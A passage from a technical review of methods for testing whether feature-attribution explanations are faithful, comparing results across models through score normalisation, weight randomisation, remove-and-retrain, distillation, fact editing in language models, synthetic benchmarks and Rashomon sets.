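g₂(x) = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄.

When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1 and the correct explanation is the list of coefficients. Deleting the inputs of g₁ from most to least important gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in the output, which average 0.75. For g₂, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are correct, but the one for g₂ gets a higher score because g₂ relies on fewer inputs.

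Interactions between inputs can make scores even less comparable across models. Edin and colleagues also built a model in which either input of a pair is enough to produce that pair's contribution, and another in which both inputs must be present. The best possible removal order scores 0.60 on the first model and the worst possible order scores 0.65 on the second, so the worst explanation of one model scores higher than the best explanation of the other.

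Their solution is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Raw scores can range from 0.50 to 0.75 for g₁ and from 0.35 to 0.90 for g₂. When each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a raw score of 0.725 becomes 0.90 for g₁ but 0.68 for g₂.

Finding the exact limits means trying every removal order, and a 12-word text has 479 million of them. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only a few of the best partial orders at each step. This search took about ten minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for a 512-token text.

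They applied the method to 12 language models, five text datasets and eight explanation methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.8 for one model and 0.3 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be poor for the first model but nearly perfect for the second. Normalising the scores changed how the models ranked by faithfulness, sometimes a lot. For comprehensiveness, the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 across datasets. When they ranked explanation methods on one model instead, the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99.

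Someone comparing methods on a single model can therefore usually skip rescaling. On a single input, rescaling can't change the order of the methods. It matters when averaging scores over models, because without it, models with a wide range count for more. In the invented example below, scores can range from 0 to 0.8 on model P and from 0 to 0.3 on model Q.

| Method | Raw score on P | Raw score on Q | Raw average | Normalised average |
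|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Method A wins on raw scores only because P has the wider range. Normalising doesn't settle what should replace removed words, since the limits depend on the same replacement. It also doesn't make all models equally easy to explain. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method still had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, although both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that explanation methods rely on assumptions that fit some models better than others.

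### When one model is enough

The bank from the earlier examples needs only the results for its own credit model. Shanklin and colleagues point out that both the text and the purpose of the US lending rules require the stated reasons to reflect the basis of the decision. Their framework for choosing a faithfulness measure covers only tests that keep the model fixed.

In this case the bank needs to know d + aₘ, which includes the effect of its own model. The remaining variance is (Vi + Vmi)/N, which shrinks as the bank adds inputs. With the numbers from the worked case, 10,000 inputs give a standard deviation of 0.002. If method A's true advantage on the bank's model is −0.03, the test will almost certainly detect it, and the bank should use method B even though A is better on average.

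Results from Hardy and colleagues support this defence. Across nine benchmarks, rankings of complete agents, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models from the same data. The tests were good enough for choosing an agent to deploy, but often not for judging which model was better in general.

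A method that always returns "x₁" is correct as long as the bank uses f₁. If the bank retrains its model and the new version relies on x₂, the method will still return "x₁", hiding the change. Testing the method on a deliberately altered copy of the model would reveal this problem in advance.

### Changing the model and the method together

Using more models helps only if every method runs on every model (a crossed design). The earlier comparison of a modified LIME on a neural network with ordinary LIME on a random forest was confounded because it changed both the method and the model.

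Elangovan and Ting tested two variants of Grad-CAM on each of three chest X-ray classifiers. For each image, they measured the overlap between the heatmaps produced before and after the last phase of training, where 1 means complete overlap. They used 2,430 images that all three classifiers labeled correctly both times.

| Method | InceptionV3 | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.519 |
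| Grad-CAM++ | 0.643 | 0.690 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks like the most stable network with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the combination of model and method. LayerCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM++ on all three networks, but its lead was 0.134 on InceptionV3 and only 0.009 on DenseNet201.

If a hospital had tested only LayerCAM on DenseNet201 and Grad-CAM++ on InceptionV3, it would have seen a gap of 0.056 between the two scores. That gap differs from LayerCAM's lead over Grad-CAM++ on each network, and the hospital couldn't have calculated either lead from those two scores.

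Varying only the model or only the explanation method avoids confounding but answers a narrower question. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) varies the model and always uses SHAP, and notes that earlier benchmarks varied the method and kept the model fixed. A study that uses only SHAP can show that explanations depend on the model, but it can't rank explanation methods.

Both methods should also run on the same inputs. Some items are harder than others, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing scores item by item, which cancels out the differences in difficulty.

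Researchers can't always test every model under every condition. One model in Noël's study, from the Gemma family, doesn't accept a separate system instruction, so Noël had to put the instruction in the user's message. Any difference between Gemma and the other families could come from the prompt format, so Noël left Gemma out of the main analysis of variance.

### Choosing the models

The variance formula assumes a random sample of models, but testers usually take whatever is available. Training their own is expensive. Sellam and colleagues needed about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips to train each copy of BERT. Public models are free, but many are variants of a few popular ones, and related models tend to shift the comparison in the same direction.

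The worked case shows how much this matters. Keep the standard deviation across models at 0.05, but suppose that most of it comes from differences between model families (0.04) and the rest from differences within them (0.03). Testing 25 models from one family on 10,000 inputs gives a variance of

0.04² + 0.03²/25 + 0.2²/10,000 = 0.00164,

and a 31% chance of picking the wrong winner for models in general. That is hardly better than the 34% from a single model. Five models from each of five families would bring it down to 15%.

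An average can hide opposite results. If method A beats method B by 0.10 on convolutional networks and loses by 0.10 on transformers, the average difference in a test with equal numbers of each is zero. The tester might conclude that the choice of method doesn't matter, even though it matters for every model in the test.

The worked case has a milder version of the same problem. Method A is better by 0.02 on average, but this difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across models, so method B is truly better on about 34% of them. Testing more models makes it more certain that A is better on average, but doesn't make A better on those models. Someone with a new model needs to know how often the better method changes from one model to another, which studies of ranking transfer measure. They also need to know whether it changes with something they can check in advance, such as the model family.

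## Experiments that change the model on purpose

Researchers who compare explanations of two ready-made models rarely know how the models' workings differ. They can avoid this problem by creating the difference themselves. They scramble a model's weights, retrain it, edit it, or build one from scratch, and then check whether the explanations change as they should. The test is only as reliable as their knowledge of what changed inside the model, and most criticism of these experiments concerns that knowledge.

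### Randomising the weights

Explanations should change when someone replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised networks layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

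The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network was randomized, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

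In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels. If a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses gave the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations couldn't have been about the link between scan and diagnosis. Gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in this test too, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit as positive evidence.

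The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the similarity measure. Once the top layers were random, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero for signed scores but stayed high for absolute values. The outline of a bird was still visible in the absolute-value maps after several rounds of randomisation. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives black background pixels a score of zero, so even random gradients leave the shape of a white digit visible.

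Later studies disputed how well these results measure quality. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran a deletion test on three image networks, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test, although it did worse than both when they randomised the weights. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, also clearly beat both methods on the deletion test.

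They found two causes. The first is that the randomisation test rewards noise. One common measure of similarity between maps A and B includes a factor that is roughly

2 × covariance(A, B) / (variance(A) + variance(B)).

If both maps have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, this factor is 0.8. For two maps of unrelated static, the covariance is zero and so is the factor. Lower similarity counts as better in this test, so a method that returns static gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks often look like static, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

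The second cause is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, so a correct explanation gives it a score of zero both before and after the change. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important, and Binder and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. Suppose a neuron has two groups with the same number of inputs, and the inputs in one group are at least ten times as strong as those in the other. With random weights, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the strong group.

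Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so an explanation that hardly changed was right. They conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that do.

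The test result also depends on the task. A trained network and a random one can produce similar maps for a photograph with one object in the middle, because both maps follow the object's outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. In one experiment, one network learned to name the digit in an image and another learned to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, since their maps highlighted the right object for each trained network and looked different from those of a random network.

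Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test in two ways. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, which removes much of the noise in the maps. With this change, gradient methods scored worse, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changed. On ResNet-18, the largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.50 to 0.46.

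The second repair, Efficient MPRT, randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

To calculate the entropy, the tester sorts the pixel scores into bins and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of pixels in each bin. Suppose a trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If randomisation spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. In a map of static, the pixel scores are already spread across the bins, so randomisation barely raises the entropy and the score is close to zero.

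With this version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Random maps usually ranked low, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly lower. The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so Hedström and colleagues count all ten, including Guided Backpropagation, as passing the yes-or-no test.

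They also checked how consistently each version of the test behaved when they disturbed the inputs and the networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings. One of the repaired versions scored highest in every setting, but the best score was only 0.74, and some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The entropy version also doesn't check what the map highlights, so a method that neatly highlighted the wrong object would pass as long as its maps became messy on a random network.

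The 2018 results are therefore a poor reason to prefer gradients to Guided Backpropagation in general, though they are good evidence against using it to look for faults in a network's upper layers. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed between "tiger cat" and "boxer" in the Grad-CAM experiments, which is separate evidence that it responds weakly to what those layers compute.

### Retraining after removing features

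Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to deal with the strange-looking images that deletion tests produce. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, retrains the network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Since the retrained network has seen such images in training, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. If the explanation is good, the loss should be large. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

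Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that this result came largely from a flaw in the test. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image. Those pixels count against the predicted class, but they often carry a lot of information about the object, and the retrained network can learn to use them.

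A feature that supports a class can still get a negative score. Suppose a network classifies pictures as "kite" or "parachute", and both classes have a raw score of 0 without a patch of coloured fabric. Adding the fabric raises the score for "kite" by 1 and the score for "parachute" by 2. When the network converts these scores to probabilities, the fabric lowers the probability of "kite" from 0.50 to 0.27. An explanation of that probability correctly gives the fabric a negative score, and ROAR then leaves the fabric in the picture.

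Cai and colleagues' main correction is to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest, and retrain. A good explanation should then preserve accuracy. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. Under ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked pixels, all three methods did worse than random, and their order changed between datasets. When Cai and colleagues kept those pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first on every dataset.

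Retraining is slow, so they also tried keeping the original network's hidden layers fixed and training only the last layer on the altered images, using 10% of the training data. They estimate that this can be 100 times faster than full retraining.

The cheaper version also fixes part of another problem, which is easiest to see with duplicate features. Suppose a dataset contains two identical columns, either of which predicts the label perfectly, and a network uses only the first. One explanation correctly names the first column and another wrongly names the second. If there are two equally common labels and the hidden layers completely ignore the second column, the accuracies are:

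| Column named | Remove it, retrain fully | Keep only it, retrain fully | Keep only it, retrain last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (used) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second (unused) | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Full retraining gives both explanations the same score, because the new network can learn to use whichever column is left. Both look useless under ROAR, which removes the named column before retraining, and both look perfect when only the named column is kept. Training only the last layer distinguishes them, because the hidden layers still don't use the second column.

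Cai and colleagues then compared six methods on two large ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the transformer Swin-T. For different shares of pixels, they trained only the last layer twice, once keeping the top-ranked pixels and once removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. Each method's overall score is the area between the two accuracy curves, so higher is better.

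| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds noise to the points along the path from baseline to input, was best on both networks. The rank correlation between the two columns is fairly high, at 0.71, but ordinary Integrated Gradients fell from second place on ResNet50 to fourth on the transformer, Swin-T, where its curves were almost the same as those for random pixels.

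They suggest two explanations for the collapse. The gradient may be nearly flat along most of the path, so that averaging it adds little. Or effects may cancel out, as they do in the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². On the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1), the two features are always equal, so the gradient is always zero. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. A path that leaves the line avoids this problem, which would explain why adding noise helped.

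The corrected test is still not neutral. Cai and colleagues take Integrated Gradients' win on the small datasets as a good sign because they expected it on theoretical grounds, but the test is supposed to check such expectations, so it can't also rely on them. They also filled the removed pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. Picard and colleagues showed that in deletion tests, a zero fill favours Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so some of its success here may come from the fill.

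### Distilling a model

Randomising or retraining a model should change its explanations. A tester can also try to change a model without changing how it reaches its answers, and the explanations should then stay the same. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, did this by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

Their models predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun should be masculine or feminine. For example, after "The bride examined the son for injuries because", a model might predict a feminine pronoun. Ding and Koehn scored each earlier word with three methods on both the original model and the distilled copy, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. Their language models were a transformer and two recurrent networks, LSTM and QRNN, which read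 a text one step at a time. The averages below cover four datasets and include only the cases where the model gave the expected answer.

| Model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| QRNN | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Transformer | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

SmoothGrad was by far the most consistent method on the transformer and the least consistent on both recurrent networks. Someone who tested only the transformer would have picked the worst method for the other two. The transformer's copy had 61% fewer parameters than the original, while the recurrent networks lost less than 20%, so the size of the change doesn't explain why SmoothGrad did so well on the transformer.

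The main objection is that distillation copies outputs, and the copy may reach them in a different way. A low correlation could then mean that the method correctly detected a difference. A separate test by Ding and Koehn hints at such differences. They checked whether the highest-scoring noun matched the model's prediction, such as a plural noun when the model predicted a plural verb. On one dataset, Integrated Gradients passed this test 80% of the time for the original QRNN and 98% for its copy.

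A high correlation doesn't prove that a method is good either, since a method that ignores the model would get a perfect score. The test is more useful for finding unstable combinations of method and model than for identifying accurate explanations. When Ding and Koehn varied the depth and width of small transformers, they found no clear pattern, and they recommend testing a method on the exact model configuration that people plan to explain.

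### Editing facts in a language model

Editing a model gives more control than distilling it, because the researcher chooses which fact to change. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses edits to test the measures by which researchers score written explanations. A ranking of explanation methods means little if it is based on a measure that can't recognise a true explanation.

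Zaman and Srivastava edit one copy of a language model to represent Rihanna as a researcher, and another to represent her as a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. For the first copy, the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is not, so a good measure of faithfulness should score the first explanation higher.

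They call their framework Causal Diagnosticity. Let F(e, M) be the score that a measure gives to explanation e of model M, and let each of n test items have a true explanation tᵢ and a false one uᵢ. The measure's diagnosticity is

D = (1/n) × the number of items for which F(tᵢ, M) > F(uᵢ, M).

A measure that always recognises the true explanation gets 1, and one that gives random scores gets 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested measures for two kinds of explanation: reasoning written before the answer, and explanations written after it. The measures work as follows:

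- Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts errors. If the answer depends on the reasoning, these changes should affect it.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should leave the answer alone.
- CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words influenced the answer and the explanation.
- Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer.
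- Counterfactual edits inserts a random word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Three of the four tasks were checking facts, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| Measure | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
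|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
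| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No measure reliably beat chance (0.5) across all tasks and both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring statistically significantly above chance in five of eight combinations of task and model, but its best score was only 0.609. The filler-token measure had the highest score in the table, 0.824 on Qwen, but on Gemma it gave the false explanation the better score most of the time. Testing only Qwen would have made this measure look like the best way to check explanations of simple facts. On questions that need several steps, no measure did significantly better than chance.

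The scores near zero are misleading because simulatability and counterfactual edits give only a few possible scores. The true and false explanations therefore often tie, and ties count as failures, so chance for these measures is well below 0.5. When Zaman and Srivastava used a yes-or-no version of filler tokens, its score on Qwen's fact-checking task fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Some of that drop comes from losing the useful information in the graded scores, but much of it probably comes from ties.

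The bigger objection is that the edits may not work. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt, where a model can ignore them. They also wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from the model. To check the edits, they measured whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly true explanation than to the false one. It nearly always did for fact checking. But on the fourth task, which used analogies about capital cities, it did less than half the time, perhaps because the models had learned the real capitals too well. CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 for Gemma on that task is therefore weak evidence that CC-SHAP works.

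Changing the model's weights instead of the prompt gave lower scores but a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 on the three tasks where this was tried. Larger Qwen models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement for the four measures tested.

### Pasting objects into scenes

Researchers can also control what a model relies on through its training data. For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, so that every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained two classifiers on the same 100,000 images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

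Removing parts of the images confirmed that the classifiers relied on different parts. With only the scene visible, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The scene classifier's accuracy rose slightly without the objects, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good explanation should therefore give the object's pixels much higher scores for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

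Their benchmark, BAM, has three measures:

- The model contrast score is the average score of the object's pixels for the object classifier minus their average score for the scene classifier. Higher is better.
- The input dependence rate uses only the scene classifier. It is the share of images in which the region under the object gets a lower score with the object there than with the original scenery.
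- The input independence rate adds a patch that looks like a dog but has been adjusted so that it barely affects the model's output. It is the share of images in which the patch changes the region's score by less than a set amount.

The first measure compares maps across models and the other two compare them across inputs, so the three are useful together. A method that returned the same map for every model and every image would score 100% on input independence but zero on the remaining two measures.

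Yang and Kim also varied how much the scene classifier relied on a dog. When dogs appeared in only one class of scene, bamboo forests, the classifier recognised 97% of those forests with the dog and 78% without it. When dogs appeared in all ten classes, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. A good explanation method should score the dog higher in the first case. This comparison checks whether explanations reflect how much the model relies on the dog, while randomising the weights checks only whether they change at all.

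They tested six feature attribution methods and one method that scores whole concepts. Some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant features, and the ranking varied across the three measures. A method can therefore do well at distinguishing two models and still highlight an irrelevant patch.

BAM's answer key covers only relative importance. The scene classifier relies on dogs less than the object classifier does, but nobody knows the correct score for either. The key may also be wrong for some images. Removing the object made the scene classifier more confident on 86.7% of the images it classified correctly and made little difference on the rest, so even a perfect method might score below 100% for input dependence. The benchmark also tests only whether unimportant features get high scores, so it could miss important features that get low scores.

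### Setting the weights by hand

Researchers can know the correct explanation more precisely if they choose every weight themselves. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each carry out one simple kind of reasoning. They compare these networks to unit tests in software, which check one function at a time. The simplest network adds up its inputs with fixed weights, and almost every method explained it perfectly.

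Four other networks were harder to explain. In the first, one feature can cancel the effect of another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In the second, two features interact, so the weight on salary depends on whether a customer is old or young. In the third, zero is a meaningful input value, as it is for heart rate. In the fourth, the gradient jumps, so a tiny change in the input can completely change a gradient-based explanation.

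The score for the first three is the average squared difference from the correct attribution. The score for the last is how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Lower is better for all four. The first number in each cell is for the hand-set network, and the second is for an ordinary network trained on the same data.

| Method | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Gradient jump |
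|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.351 | 1.9 / 17.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 1.9 / 96.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 1.9 / 17.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 2.1 / 4.7 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
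| LIME, linear regression | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 2.0 / 55.2 |
| LIME, lasso regression | 0.092 / 0.113 | 0.090 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.230 | 2.8 / 2.8 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Lasso regression is linear regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values.

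The first three methods listed, which are based on gradients or activations, all failed the cancellation test in the same way. When one feature cancels another in the hand-set network, the gradient in the hidden layer drops to zero, and both features get a score of zero. Shapley value sampling did best because it tries features in many combinations, including ones where the cancelling feature is absent. KernelSHAP estimates the same values but did much worse, so its error probably comes from its approximation.

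On interactions, only the gradient and activation methods got perfect scores. The others may have lost points simply because they define credit differently. Lee and colleagues worked out the correct answers by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, while Shapley values divide the credit for an interaction between the features involved.

Tests with the suite also revealed a software problem. On a network in which some inputs have no effect on the predicted probabilities, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 with the default settings of Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues followed the steps recommended by DeepLIFT's inventors. Researchers who used only the default version would have mistakenly attributed the error to the method instead of the code.

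### From hand-set networks to trained ones

Whether a failure matters for an ordinary network depends on its cause. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the input's value, so in any network it gives a score of zero to an input that is zero. A hospital whose records code a stopped heart as zero can rule the method out without testing its own model. The cancellation failure is less general. The errors of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-set network to about 0.06 on trained ones, close to the error of Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients disappear completely.

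Passing a test on a hand-set network is weaker evidence of how a method performs on trained ones. Integrated Gradients had no error on the interaction network. But it gives no credit to either feature in (x₁ − x₂)² when the two are equal, and it did little better than random on Swin-T. Its explanations were also much less stable on trained networks with a gradient jump, scoring 17.9 against 1.9.

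Even the size of a method's error becomes uncertain once the network is trained. The networks trained on the cancellation data made prediction errors, so they hadn't learned the rule exactly. An accurate explanation of what they did learn would still differ from the answer key.

The same uncertainty affects the suite's image tests, in which a network has to recognise a shape on a textured background. When the background gave no clue to the shape, three attribution methods placed about 95% of their scores inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers lack a built-in preference for combining nearby pixels. The test doesn't show whether the transformer used more of the background or the methods described the transformer less accurately.

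## Comparisons of models that predict equally well

Two trained models can predict equally well and still get different explanations. Either the models rely on different features or the explanation method is at fault. For ordinary models, we can't tell which, because nobody has known correct explanations to compare against.

Researchers call a group of models that predict about equally well on a task a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. It usually includes every model whose error is within some margin of the lowest. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026), for example, allows an error up to 15% above the lowest. Equally accurate models don't always give the same answers. Two models that are each right on 95% of inputs disagree on 10% if they make their mistakes on different ones. Many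 studies therefore compare explanations only on inputs where the models agree.

### Two features that carry the same information

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income x₁ and savings x₂, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between them is 0.98, and the score to predict is their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. One model is f(x) = x₁ and another is g(x) = x₂. Each misses by half the gap between income and savings, so both have the same mean squared error:

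(1 − 0.98)/2 = 0.01.

Both models account for about 99% of the variation in the score, but the correct explanation of f includes only income and the correct explanation of g includes only savings. The models give very different outputs for someone with an income of 2 and savings of 0. The lender's data will hardly ever include such a person, because the typical gap between the two features is only 0.2.

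Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when training can produce models that order features differently, no explanation method can give a ranking that is faithful to each model, stays the same whichever model training produces, and puts every pair of features in order. If training can produce either f or g, such a ranking must place income above savings, which is wrong for g, or savings above income, which is wrong for f. The lender therefore has to give up one of the three requirements.

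They also looked for this effect in real data by training 50 models on measurements of breast tumour cells with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the "worst perimeter" and the "worst area", swapped places in the SHAP ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2%, because one feature clearly mattered more. To swap often, features must therefore be about equally useful as well as correlated. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

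### Retraining the same architecture

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained neural networks while changing only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate (the share of neurons that training randomly switches off). They then trained a simple classifier to look at an explanation and tell which of two networks it came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the consistency of the two sets of explanations is

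1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|.

Consistency is 1 when a classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. With SHAP, average consistency was between 0 and 0.07 for single networks trained on handwritten digits, and 0.33 for networks trained on chest X-rays. Support vector machines, an older kind of model, scored 0.94 on the digits.

This measure is very strict. If one network's maps always gave a certain pixel a slightly higher score, the classifier could be right every time and the consistency would be zero, even though the maps looked the same. The low scores show that the explanations differed systematically, but the differences may be small.

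In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) used ordinary correlations, which do show the size of the difference. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times with different seeds to tell news articles from opinion pieces, and used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the models' output for two short news passages. The correlation between explanations from different models was about 0.15 on one passage and 0.39 on the other. Some of the 200 models were significantly more accurate than others, but the results were similar (0.15 and 0.42) for the 100 most accurate models, which did not differ significantly in accuracy. On a passage about a parliamentary motion, two models' explanations highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while a third highlighted nouns such as "parties" and "government".

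Two passages and one explanation method are a narrow basis for a general claim, and both studies are now mainly of historical interest. More recent work tries to separate the sources of randomness. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in data order or only in dropout pattern. It compared explanations from four methods on three tabular and two image datasets. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally led to the least overlap between the top features. On the images, the source of randomness made less difference.

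Changing the starting weights also often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, so a smaller group of equally accurate models could have larger disagreements than a bigger group. A tester therefore can't use the number of such models to predict how much their explanations will vary.

Some of the variation between runs could come from the explanation method, because the general form of SHAP relies on random sampling. Caraker and colleagues checked this on the tumour data. Across 20 neural networks, 87% of feature pairs swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons. When they explained a single network 20 times with different random samples, only 11% of pairs did so, and larger samples reduced this to 4%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the networks.

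### Changing the class of model

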